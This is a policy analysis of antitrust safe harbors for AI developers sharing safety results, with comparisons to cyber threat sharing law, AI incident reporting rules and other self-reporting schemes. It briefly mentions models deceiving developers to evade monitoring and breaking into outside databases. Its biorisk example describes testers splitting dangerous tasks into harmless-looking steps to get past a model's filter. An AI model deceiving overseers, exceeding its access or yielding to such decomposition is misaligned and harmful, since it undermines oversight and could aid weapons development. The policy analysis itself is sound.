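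On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley also refused to support an exemption, saying the companies could use it to collude.

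The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed on September 18 in federal court in California. Four people who pay for AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and treble damages, or three times their proven losses. Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," as Stan reported.

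The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Courts can infer one from an invitation and the replies to it, but executives who say they like an idea have not necessarily promised to do anything. The statements described in news reports set no common date or speed. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how much better the models would otherwise have become, which would be very difficult because they sued six days after the essay. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but the engineers' case suggests that they don't need to.

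The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. This should worry anyone designing a safe harbor, because if courts accept this reasoning, companies will have good reason not to ask for permission. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for an exemption, and antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. But that leaves open whether a plaintiff can use such a request as evidence about other conduct.

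*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no court had certified a class by October 3. The case was therefore still at an early stage, and the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers.

The Trump administration's response in October was hostile. It called the companies' approach to Congress and regulators "moat-digging," an attempt to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another senior US official had been more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

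The White House encouraged some of these safety measures through its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. The Accord supported steps similar to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. But official encouragement does not protect companies from antitrust suits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for fixing prices, even if government employees had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it.

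*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI-driven development. Speed limits set by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem because each developer would slow down to obey the law, without needing an agreement with its rivals.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

Congress can protect companies from private plaintiffs, which the antitrust agencies cannot do. This is the best argument for an exemption, and *Buist* strengthens it because private plaintiffs brought that case. An exemption would matter most for agreements on pace, where developers may have no good defense under existing law.

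But it would also let private companies decide how much competition the public gets. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even if its concern is sincere, a company in the lead can benefit from a slowdown because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. Karpf therefore questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

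The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views in November on whether rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. The most common answer was that they need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies should not even be asked to weigh safety against lost competition, because they lack the expertise and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids it.

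The same expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. This flexibility benefits the public but gives developers less to rely on, as the end of the health care safety zone showed. The expert also saw a risk that short-term politics would shape an exemption, though politics affects agencies too, as the hostility between successive FTC leaders suggests.

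Some experts wanted neither an exemption nor guidance. One argued that a standards body could handle safety concerns under existing law. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance because developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), and wrote about how to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington.

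The Chamber asked about slowing and coordinating releases, so the answers are much less informative about whether developers need protection for sharing test results. The case for an exemption is weaker for such sharing, because the law already permits much of it. But developers lack a dependable way to find out which exchanges are legally safe. Guidance can help, and a statute could limit damages without permitting rivals to set the pace of progress. If the public wants slower development, legislators can require it openly, and outsiders can check that companies comply.

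### Legal routes that already exist

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The table lists four existing sources of protection or guidance.

| Route | What it offers | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice business review letter | The department's present enforcement intention for a proposed plan | The FTC, states and private plaintiffs; the department if it changes its mind |
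| FTC advisory opinion | Advice on a proposed plan, with some protection for past reliance if the commissioners themselves issue it | The Department of Justice, states and private plaintiffs |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment, and single damages for ventures that notify the agencies | Anyone who could sue before, though private plaintiffs can recover less |
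| 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity | The agencies' general view of sharing technical threat information | The agencies, states and private plaintiffs |

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Department of Justice before carrying it out. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, that it might sue or that it will not give a view. It publishes the letter and usually the request, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential business information. In 2020 Eli Lilly and five other drug companies used this procedure to share information about manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 antibody treatments, and promised not to exchange prices. During the pandemic the antitrust agencies aimed to answer such requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. AI developers would need similarly fast answers, because a model can go from its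 final safety tests to release within weeks.

An FTC advisory opinion works in much the same way but handles withdrawal better. If the commissioners rescind an opinion, they grandfather past conduct by not proceeding against a company for what it did in good faith reliance on the opinion, as long as the company had disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told. Opinions from the FTC's staff are easier to obtain but do not bind the commissioners.

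The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research and testing, including the exchange and analysis of research information. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the participants also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful private plaintiff can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. A $50 million jury award would therefore stay at $50 million instead of being tripled to $150 million. The agencies publish the participants' names and the venture's objectives, so outsiders can see who is relying on the protection, which was not possible under the old safety zone.

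The Act suits the sharing of evaluations fairly well. It would be of little use for an agreement to slow AI development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research or the marketing of their products. It also excludes exchanging information about prices, costs and sales unless the venture reasonably needs it. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organizations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

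The Department of Justice and FTC said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate cybersecurity sharing, because threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting cyber threat sharing from antitrust law. The agencies' reasoning applies well to methods for testing a model but less well to the results. Unlike a description of malware, test results may reveal a lot about a company's next product.

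### An exchange of biological-risk results

Suppose developers A and B both plan to release a model in the spring. Each runs the same test of 100 laboratory tasks that would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and each has independently decided that a score above 60 calls for stronger safeguards. B's model scores 48. A's model also scores below 60 at first, but reaches 71 when testers break each task into small, harmless-looking steps. A's old filter checked each message separately, but A then finds that a filter that reads whole conversations blocks most of this help.

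B can make its model safer if it learns the step-by-step method, that a model crossed the threshold, and the design of the filter. It might repeat its test and find that its own model now scores 66. It does not need to know A's release date, A's prices or how much computing power A used in training.

The threshold result still has commercial value, because a developer that fails a safety test may have to delay its release. Suppose B can launch a month early by spending an extra $5 million, and would gain $20 million if A were about to launch. If B thinks there is an even chance that A is about to launch, its expected gain of $10 million exceeds the cost, so it goes ahead. If B learns that A has failed the test and needs two more months, it saves the $5 million and launches later. Customers then wait longer for B's model, even though the two developers never agreed to a delay.

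The numerical conditions of the old safety zone would make this exchange nearly useless, because a safety warning has to be recent and specific. With a three-month delay, B might get the warning after releasing its model, and B could not learn from an average of five developers' scores how A's testers got past the safeguards. The conditions for sharing evaluations should therefore control what developers share and what they do with it.

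| Information | Why B might need it | What it reveals about A's plans | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | To look for the same danger | Usually little | Share at once |
| Threshold result | To know that a new test is urgent | A possible delay | Share at once, without A's name or the model's |
| Fix | To protect its own users | Some technical know-how | Share at once; B decides whether to use it |
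| Exact score | To compare testing methods | How capable an unreleased model is | Independent third party holds it until release |
| Training compute | To study how danger grows with scale | A's spending and ambitions | Third party may analyze it but not pass it on |
| Release date and price | No safety reason | A's commercial strategy | Do not share |

As with wage surveys, removing a developer's name helps only if enough other developers take part. A third party could also send warnings only when a model crosses the threshold. Rivals would then learn very little from the absence of a warning, since the developer might have passed the test or not run it yet.

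A safe harbor for such exchanges could have these qualifying conditions:

1. Before the first exchange, the developers file a written plan with both antitrust agencies, naming the participants, the dangers they will test for and the kinds of information they will share. The agencies publish a summary.
2. The developers share only methods, threshold results and fixes that others reasonably need to find or reduce those dangers.
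3. An independent third party handles every exchange, removes commercial information and keeps records that the agencies can inspect.
4. Each developer decides alone whether and when to release a model, and does not discuss that decision with the others.
5. Other developers can join on equal terms, subject to security checks.
6. The agencies and outside experts review the list of dangers and tests at least once a year.

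Developers would have some room to game the second condition by presenting a comparison of their products' general abilities as a safety test, so the condition requires them to show that others reasonably need the information. The fourth condition is harder to enforce because two developers that receive the same warning may each have good reason to delay. The third party's records would help investigators determine whether the developers decided separately or together. The fifth condition keeps the exchange open to newcomers, but participants could abuse the security checks to exclude a rival, so applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the group.

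Developers that meet these conditions should get rule-of-reason treatment and face only single damages, which is close to what the 1984 Act already offers. Both agencies could also promise not to sue over conduct that took place while their approval was in force. Lawmakers should bar plaintiffs from presenting a developer's application as evidence that it knew it was breaking the law.

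## The US law protecting cyber threat sharing and its lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a safe harbor for companies, including competitors, that share technical information about computer attacks with each other. Unlike the antitrust agencies' safety zone, it blocks lawsuits by private plaintiffs as well as by the government, so it is closer to what AI developers have asked for. The law had a ten-year sunset, and Congress let it expire for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. The lapse gave some indication of how companies behave when such a protection disappears.

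The Act has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created under a separate law in 2018. The agency runs the government's main system for exchanging threat information. The Act's main opponent in the Senate objected to the agency rather than to the Act itself.

### What companies may share and what protects them

Under the Act, a bank that receives an email carrying malicious software may send other companies and the federal government a "cyber threat indicator," such as the address of the server that the software contacts. It may also send a "defensive measure," such as a filter that blocks the email. Sharing is voluntary for companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). Federal agencies must share threat information with each other and with the private sector.

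Before sharing anything, the bank must remove personal data that is not directly related to the threat. It could pass on the attacker's email address, but not the names of the customers who received the email. One law firm's review, quoted in Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before its too late*, called this one of the Act's most challenging obligations. As a second check, software in the government's system flags possible personal data and analysts delete whatever is irrelevant. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found personal data shared in violation of the Act. Requiring companies to remove this data is a good qualifying condition because it protects people who have no say in the exchange, and a company can largely check for itself whether it has complied.

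The Act protects companies that meet its conditions in several ways. The table draws on a summary by the legal website Lawfare and on the law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, which discusses some of the limits.

| Protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow the Act. For sharing with the government, this mainly covers information sent through the Department of Homeland Security. |
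| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other respond. They may not fix prices or exchange prices, costs or future competitive plans. |
| Public records | Governments do not have to release the shared information under federal or state disclosure laws. |
| Privilege | A company does not lose legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, by sharing the information. It also keeps ownership of its proprietary information. |
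| Regulatory use | Agencies face limits on using the information in enforcement against the company, though an exception lets them use it to inform regulation. |

The law gives companies immunity from liability for sharing threat information, but not for the attack itself. If thieves empty customers' accounts, the customers can still sue the bank for poor security. A similar law for AI would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a fault, but people injured by the fault could still seek damages.

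The antitrust protection distinguishes technical warnings from commercial plans, as an exchange of AI safety results would also need to. Unlike the safety zone, it does not require a three-month delay or at least five contributors, because defenders need to know exactly what to block while an attack is under way.

### Sharing while the protection was in force

In 2016 the government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that sends indicators directly between computers. Its participants include companies, federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Office of Inspector General, the internal auditor of the Department of Homeland Security.

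| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the volume of sharing fell by 93%. The inspector general blamed the agency for doing too little to recruit participants. But most of the fall in volume happened because a federal partner that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. The partner left over unspecified security concerns, according to the American Security Project, a think tank.

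The declines in participants and volume had little to do with each other. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of participants halved, but volume fell by only 18%. The following year, the number of participants fell by 10%, while volume fell by 92%.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies, adding more than 4 million indicators to each. All other participants together supplied fewer than 2.3 million of the year's 10.3 million indicators. If the company sent the same indicators to both collections, the total counts them twice.

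The Act's protections were in force throughout these years, so they cannot explain why sharing collapsed and then recovered. Fear of private lawsuits is an unlikely reason for a federal agency to stop sharing, and the Act gave agencies a duty to share. Liability protection may still have encouraged some companies to take part. The number of participants grew until 2020, and IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center for exchanging threat information, credits the Act with removing risks that had kept many companies out. But banks had been sharing through their own center since 1999, long before they had this protection. Legal protection seems to remove one obstacle for companies that have other reasons to share. They also need someone to invite them, staff to do the work and useful information in return.

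The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of how much good the sharing does. A list of a million addresses that attackers have already abandoned counts as a million indicators, while a note explaining how attackers are getting into a particular hospital system may count as one. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), an agency reported a 162% rise in indicators between 2019 and 2020, but the auditors could not validate that figure. The companies and federal bodies they interviewed said most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. eWeek's early report on the program, *Cyber-Threat Data Sharing Off to Slow Start Despite U.S. Legislation*, described recipients who got thousands of indicators and did not know what to do with them.

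The number of participants can understate the program's reach. The platform that joined in 2024 counts as one participant even though it passes on data from many customers. Other organizations receive the government's indicators through an industry center or a commercial product and may not be counted.

The auditors' later review was more encouraging about the automated system's usefulness. Participants who replied said it helped them protect their networks, but only 10 of the 135 approached did so, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also took a more favorable view of the Act in 2025. The Act also protects sharing outside the automated system, so it can be useful despite that system's poor figures. IT-ISAC argues that success should be measured by whether shared information helps other participants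 reduce their risk. An exchange of AI safety warnings could apply this measure by recording how often a recipient found or fixed a fault because of a warning.

### How the Act lapsed and came back

Renewal had support from both parties, the Trump administration and major industry groups. The obstacle was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wanted any long-term renewal to limit the government's power to pressure social media companies to restrict speech, because he believed the cybersecurity agency had pressured them under President Biden. The agency's former leaders denied it.

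Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Peters proposed renaming the Act the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act, but a new name would not have removed Paul's reason for blocking it. The sunset let Paul demand concessions on a different subject, and he would have had much less leverage if the Act had been permanent.

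Since a separate renewal bill could not get past Paul, supporters attached short extensions to government funding bills. This made the Act depend on budget disputes as well:

- On September 30, 2025, the Act expired, and a government shutdown began the next day.
- On November 12, the law that ended the shutdown revived the Act until January 30, 2026.
- After that date the Act lapsed again for several days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes.
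- On February 3, 2026, President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026. It applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.
- In September, another funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version contained one, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). By then, Congress was extending the law, which had originally run for ten years, by only a few weeks or months at a time.

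Lawmakers included the sunset partly to make Congress update the Act as technology changed. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), by two researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the sunset produced repeated lapses and no reform. The paper recommends making the Act permanent, or at least renewing it for much longer periods, and leaving updates to ordinary hearings and amendments. The record since 2025 supports this criticism, though it does not show that Congress would update a permanent law any sooner.

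The Act needs updating, since its definitions do not specifically mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that one could argue the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he wanted Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. An AI developer could probably use the Act today to warn others about hackers trying to steal its model. The Act fits much less well if the developer wants to share a method for getting a model to explain how to grow a virus, because using that method does not require attacking a computer system.

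### Forecasts of collapse and what companies did

Before the Act expired, Emily Park, a Democratic Senate staffer, predicted "maybe an 80 to 90% reduction" in the flow of threat information. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, expected the vast majority of private sharing to stop. She argued that the decision to share would move from a company's security chief to its top lawyer, who would worry about antitrust suits. CyberScoop's *Here’s what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* reported both forecasts, but noted that Park's was on the high side and that some of the organizations giving warnings benefited from the law.

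Others expected much less disruption. American Banker's *Key cybersecurity law expires, leaving banks exposed* reported that the banks' sharing center said it expected no effect on its members. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, agreed that banks could keep sharing with each other but thought other industries would share less. This could hurt banks too, because they depend on outside technology companies for much of their computing.

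Many companies kept sharing threat information during the lapse. MLex's *Companies still sharing US cyberthreat intel despite lapse of liability law* reported that they did so in the hope that Congress would renew the program. Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, told the government technology news site MeriTalk that it would carry on as though the protections were still in place because it expected some form of renewal.

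Shuart was right that lawyers would become more involved. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) described legal teams working out what their companies shared and with whom. Some drew up new agreements with other companies, while others searched for automatic connections that sent out information without review. A former official of the cybersecurity agency, who expected no immediate disruption, told MeriTalk that companies with new information would have to consult their lawyers before sharing it. Even a short legal review can do harm if attackers use the same method on other companies in the meantime.

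CNAS concluded that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing center, had reported that companies were less willing to share with the government. A director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said its industry was involving lawyers more often. In October 2026, after a year of lapses and short extensions, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. His view carries some weight because he wants Congress to renew the Act and had warned that a lapse would reduce sharing.

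These accounts are impressions from people in the industry, not counts of what companies shared before and during the lapse. They are consistent with a moderate decline but hard to reconcile with a fall of 80% or more. However, Tews (2025), in *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, stated that the expiry "has led to an estimated 80 percent decrease" in sharing. Tews does not say who made the estimate or how, and the number matches the low end of Park's forecast. The article appeared on November 17, five days after Congress revived the Act, but still called for its immediate renewal. Readers would need to know where the figure came from before citing it as a measured result of the lapse.

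### Why the lapse is a weak test of permanent withdrawal

Companies had good reason to think the protection would return. By late October 2025, senators had introduced a bill to renew the Act for ten years, retroactive to October 1, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2025). A lawsuit over information a company shared that month would take far longer than six weeks to reach judgment, and by then Congress might have restored the immunity.

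Suppose a company gains $50,000 from sharing a set of indicators, mostly because other companies send it useful warnings in return. Without protection, it expects the sharing to cost it $200,000 in legal fees and damages on average. If r is the probability that Congress restores full protection retroactively, the company shares when

(1 − r) × $200,000 < $50,000,

which means that r must be above 0.75. A company that puts r at 0.9 expects legal costs of only $20,000, so it continues to share during the lapse. If Congress repealed the Act for good, r would be zero and the same company would stop. Its behavior in October 2025 would therefore reveal very little about what it would do after a permanent repeal.

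Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, advised clients that the Act's protections still applied to information shared before it expired, even without a renewal. Companies also still had the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Both the protections for past sharing and the statement would remain after a permanent repeal. Together with the banks' long history of sharing, they suggest that some exchanges would survive a repeal.

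The government shutdown makes the effects of the lapse even harder to judge. The cybersecurity agency was due to furlough nearly 65% of its staff, and it announced further cuts during the shutdown. Any drop in the government warnings companies received in October 2025 may have been due more to the staff shortage than to the lapse. If companies shared less with the agency, one reason may have been that fewer people were there to respond.

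Six weeks is also too short to show slow effects. A company that already has contracts, trained staff and connected computers may keep sharing out of habit, but one that has never shared must first persuade its lawyers. Daniel told Roll Call that the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share and existing ones from sharing more. If the protection ended permanently, exchanges might shrink over several years as members left and nobody replaced them.

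Better data on the lapse would have to come from many separate companies. The automated system's total would be a poor guide because one platform supplied most of the system's indicators in 2024. If that platform had disconnected in October 2025, the total would have fallen sharply even if every other company had kept sharing as before. If it had stayed connected, the total could have changed little even if dozens of smaller companies had stopped sharing.

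## Protection for companies that report AI incidents

A developer that reports an AI incident to a government is describing its own failure, often to officials who can punish it, whereas a company that shares a threat warning under the 2015 Act is usually describing someone else's attack. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some AI incident reports compulsory, but none of their laws protects the reporting company from liability for what it discloses. American regulators have offered such protection to pilots, polluters and price-fixers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

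### What developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The first two are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, and each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

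If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would therefore not have to report it to California unless someone was harmed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a report of any unauthorized access to weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was harmed.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
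| California SB 53 | The four events above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents," under a law revised to resemble California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Critical safety incidents," under a law closely modeled on California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general; police or a safety agency in the 24-hour cases |
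| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act | California's four events, without the injury requirement | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Department of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in; police in the 24-hour cases |

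The Illinois and New York laws take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes how closely the Illinois law follows the other two. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The act would override state reporting rules aimed at AI developers, but its prospects are uncertain. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

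*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats incident reports as evidence for future lawmaking. It urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that models have already broken into outside databases, incidents that California's definition would usually exclude because nobody is injured. The state's first anonymized summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, so there is no official count yet of reports made under the law.

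### Who can use a report against the company

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. But the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and the law doesn't bar those bodies from using a report against the company. An injured person could also demand the company's own copy in a lawsuit, because the exemption only limits what the government has to release.

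In Illinois, the reports go directly to the attorney general, who also brings the cases. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could also sue for penalties. The act would exempt outside verifiers' assessments from the federal freedom of information law. It contains no such exemption for incident reports, though it limits which officials may see them. It would also give licensed verifiers broad immunity, but none to a developer that reported its own fault.

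SB 53 contains one safe harbor, which spares developers from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. California may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that declares it will follow the federal rule counts as complying with California's. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent. Developers stay protected until the designation is revoked, so the law specifies both when to withdraw the safe harbor and how to treat earlier conduct. The protection covers only the duty to report, not liability for the incident.

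The main incentive to report is therefore the penalty for silence. California's legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while it was considering SB 53. In the earlier example, reporting a fault without protection cost a company $40 million, while silence cost it $10 million on average. Since the chance of discovery was one in five, an extra $1 million penalty for hiding the fault raises the expected cost of silence to only $10.2 million.

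The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day could matter much more. If the company hid the fault for 100 days beyond the deadline, the expected cost of silence would rise to $30 million. Reporting without protection would still cost more, at $40 million. Qualifying for the safe harbor costs the company $1 million, so reporting becomes worthwhile once the remaining penalty is below $29 million. The safe harbor would then have to remove only about 28% of the $40 million, compared with about 78% if there were no penalty for silence. A strict duty to report therefore lets lawmakers offer much less protection.

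### Reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the following year. To make people more willing to file reports, in 1976 it arranged for them to go to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots.

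NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System still operates. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to the database, and they return a dated slip to the reporter as proof of filing. FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the program does not cover. The FAA can still prove a violation from radar or a controller's account. If it does, the pilot can produce the slip and avoid a fine or a suspended license by meeting these conditions:

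- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The violation stays on the pilot's record, so the protection combines a use restriction with a waived penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports. They are very useful for finding hazards, such as two airports with confusingly similar procedures, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people saw it without reporting it.

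Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee's report goes to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union, and the members must agree on what to do. These programs treat a report especially leniently if it is the only way the FAA could have learned of the event. They exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, and intentional disregard for safety.

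Between 2006 and 2008, pilots' reporting programs lapsed at Delta, Comair, American and US Airways, mainly because of disputes over whether an airline could discipline pilots over events they had reported. The FAA still promised leniency, but that could not resolve a dispute between pilots and their employer. An AI engineer who reports a fault could also face discipline from their employer if the law protected only the company.

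The suspensions stopped those airlines' joint review of new pilot reports, but there seems to be no published count of how much information was lost. Pilots could still report to NASA, and its waiver remained available, so we can't tell from the suspensions how many would have kept reporting without any protection. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the FAA pressed airlines to adopt such programs. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that year that the FAA was making little use of the reports to look for national trends. That is a serious failing, because the public gives up penalties in exchange for information that officials are supposed to use.

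### Companies that disclose pollution violations

Pilots have a strong personal reason to make flying safer, but a company may care mainly about cost. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy is therefore closer to a safe harbor for AI developers. The agency divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the law and an amount based on how serious the violation was. A company that qualifies still has to pay back what it saved, but it can avoid the rest.

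To avoid all of the penalty beyond what it saved by breaking the rule, the company must find the violation through an audit or a similar system, report it within 21 days, generally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. If it meets every condition except finding the violation systematically, the agency removes 75% of that further penalty. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, faces a further $300,000 for the violation, and meets the other conditions. It pays $200,000 if an audit found the problem and $275,000 if someone noticed it by chance.

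The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, and repeats of the same or a closely related violation at the same site within three years. It also excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires, because a discount would mostly reward the company for obeying the law.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with violations the agency found through its own enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and many were failures to file reports or keep records rather than illegal pollution. Companies may have been hiding their worst violations, or companies careful enough to run audits may have had few serious ones. The policy's exclusion of serious harm may also have contributed. Small violations can still matter, since firefighters need to know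 what chemicals a factory stores, but an agency that judged the policy by the number of disclosures would have overestimated its success.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied why companies disclosed and what they did afterwards. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they combined disclosure records with data on inspections, enforcement and state law. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The two incentives seem to work together, as the daily penalty and the safe harbor do in the reporting example.

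Their *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and much less likely if they had poor compliance records. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected facilities less after they disclosed, and that those facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging, but the companies chose whether to disclose, and managers who were already planning improvements may have been the most willing to do so. None of the three studies supports replacing inspections with a safe harbor.

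### Cartel leniency

The Department of Justice's leniency policy offers much more. The first cartel member to confess and cooperate can escape criminal prosecution, along with its cooperating employees, while the other members face heavy fines and prison sentences. The department introduced the policy in 1978 but received only about one application a year until 1993, when it made leniency automatic for a company that qualified before an investigation began. Applications then rose to about one a month.

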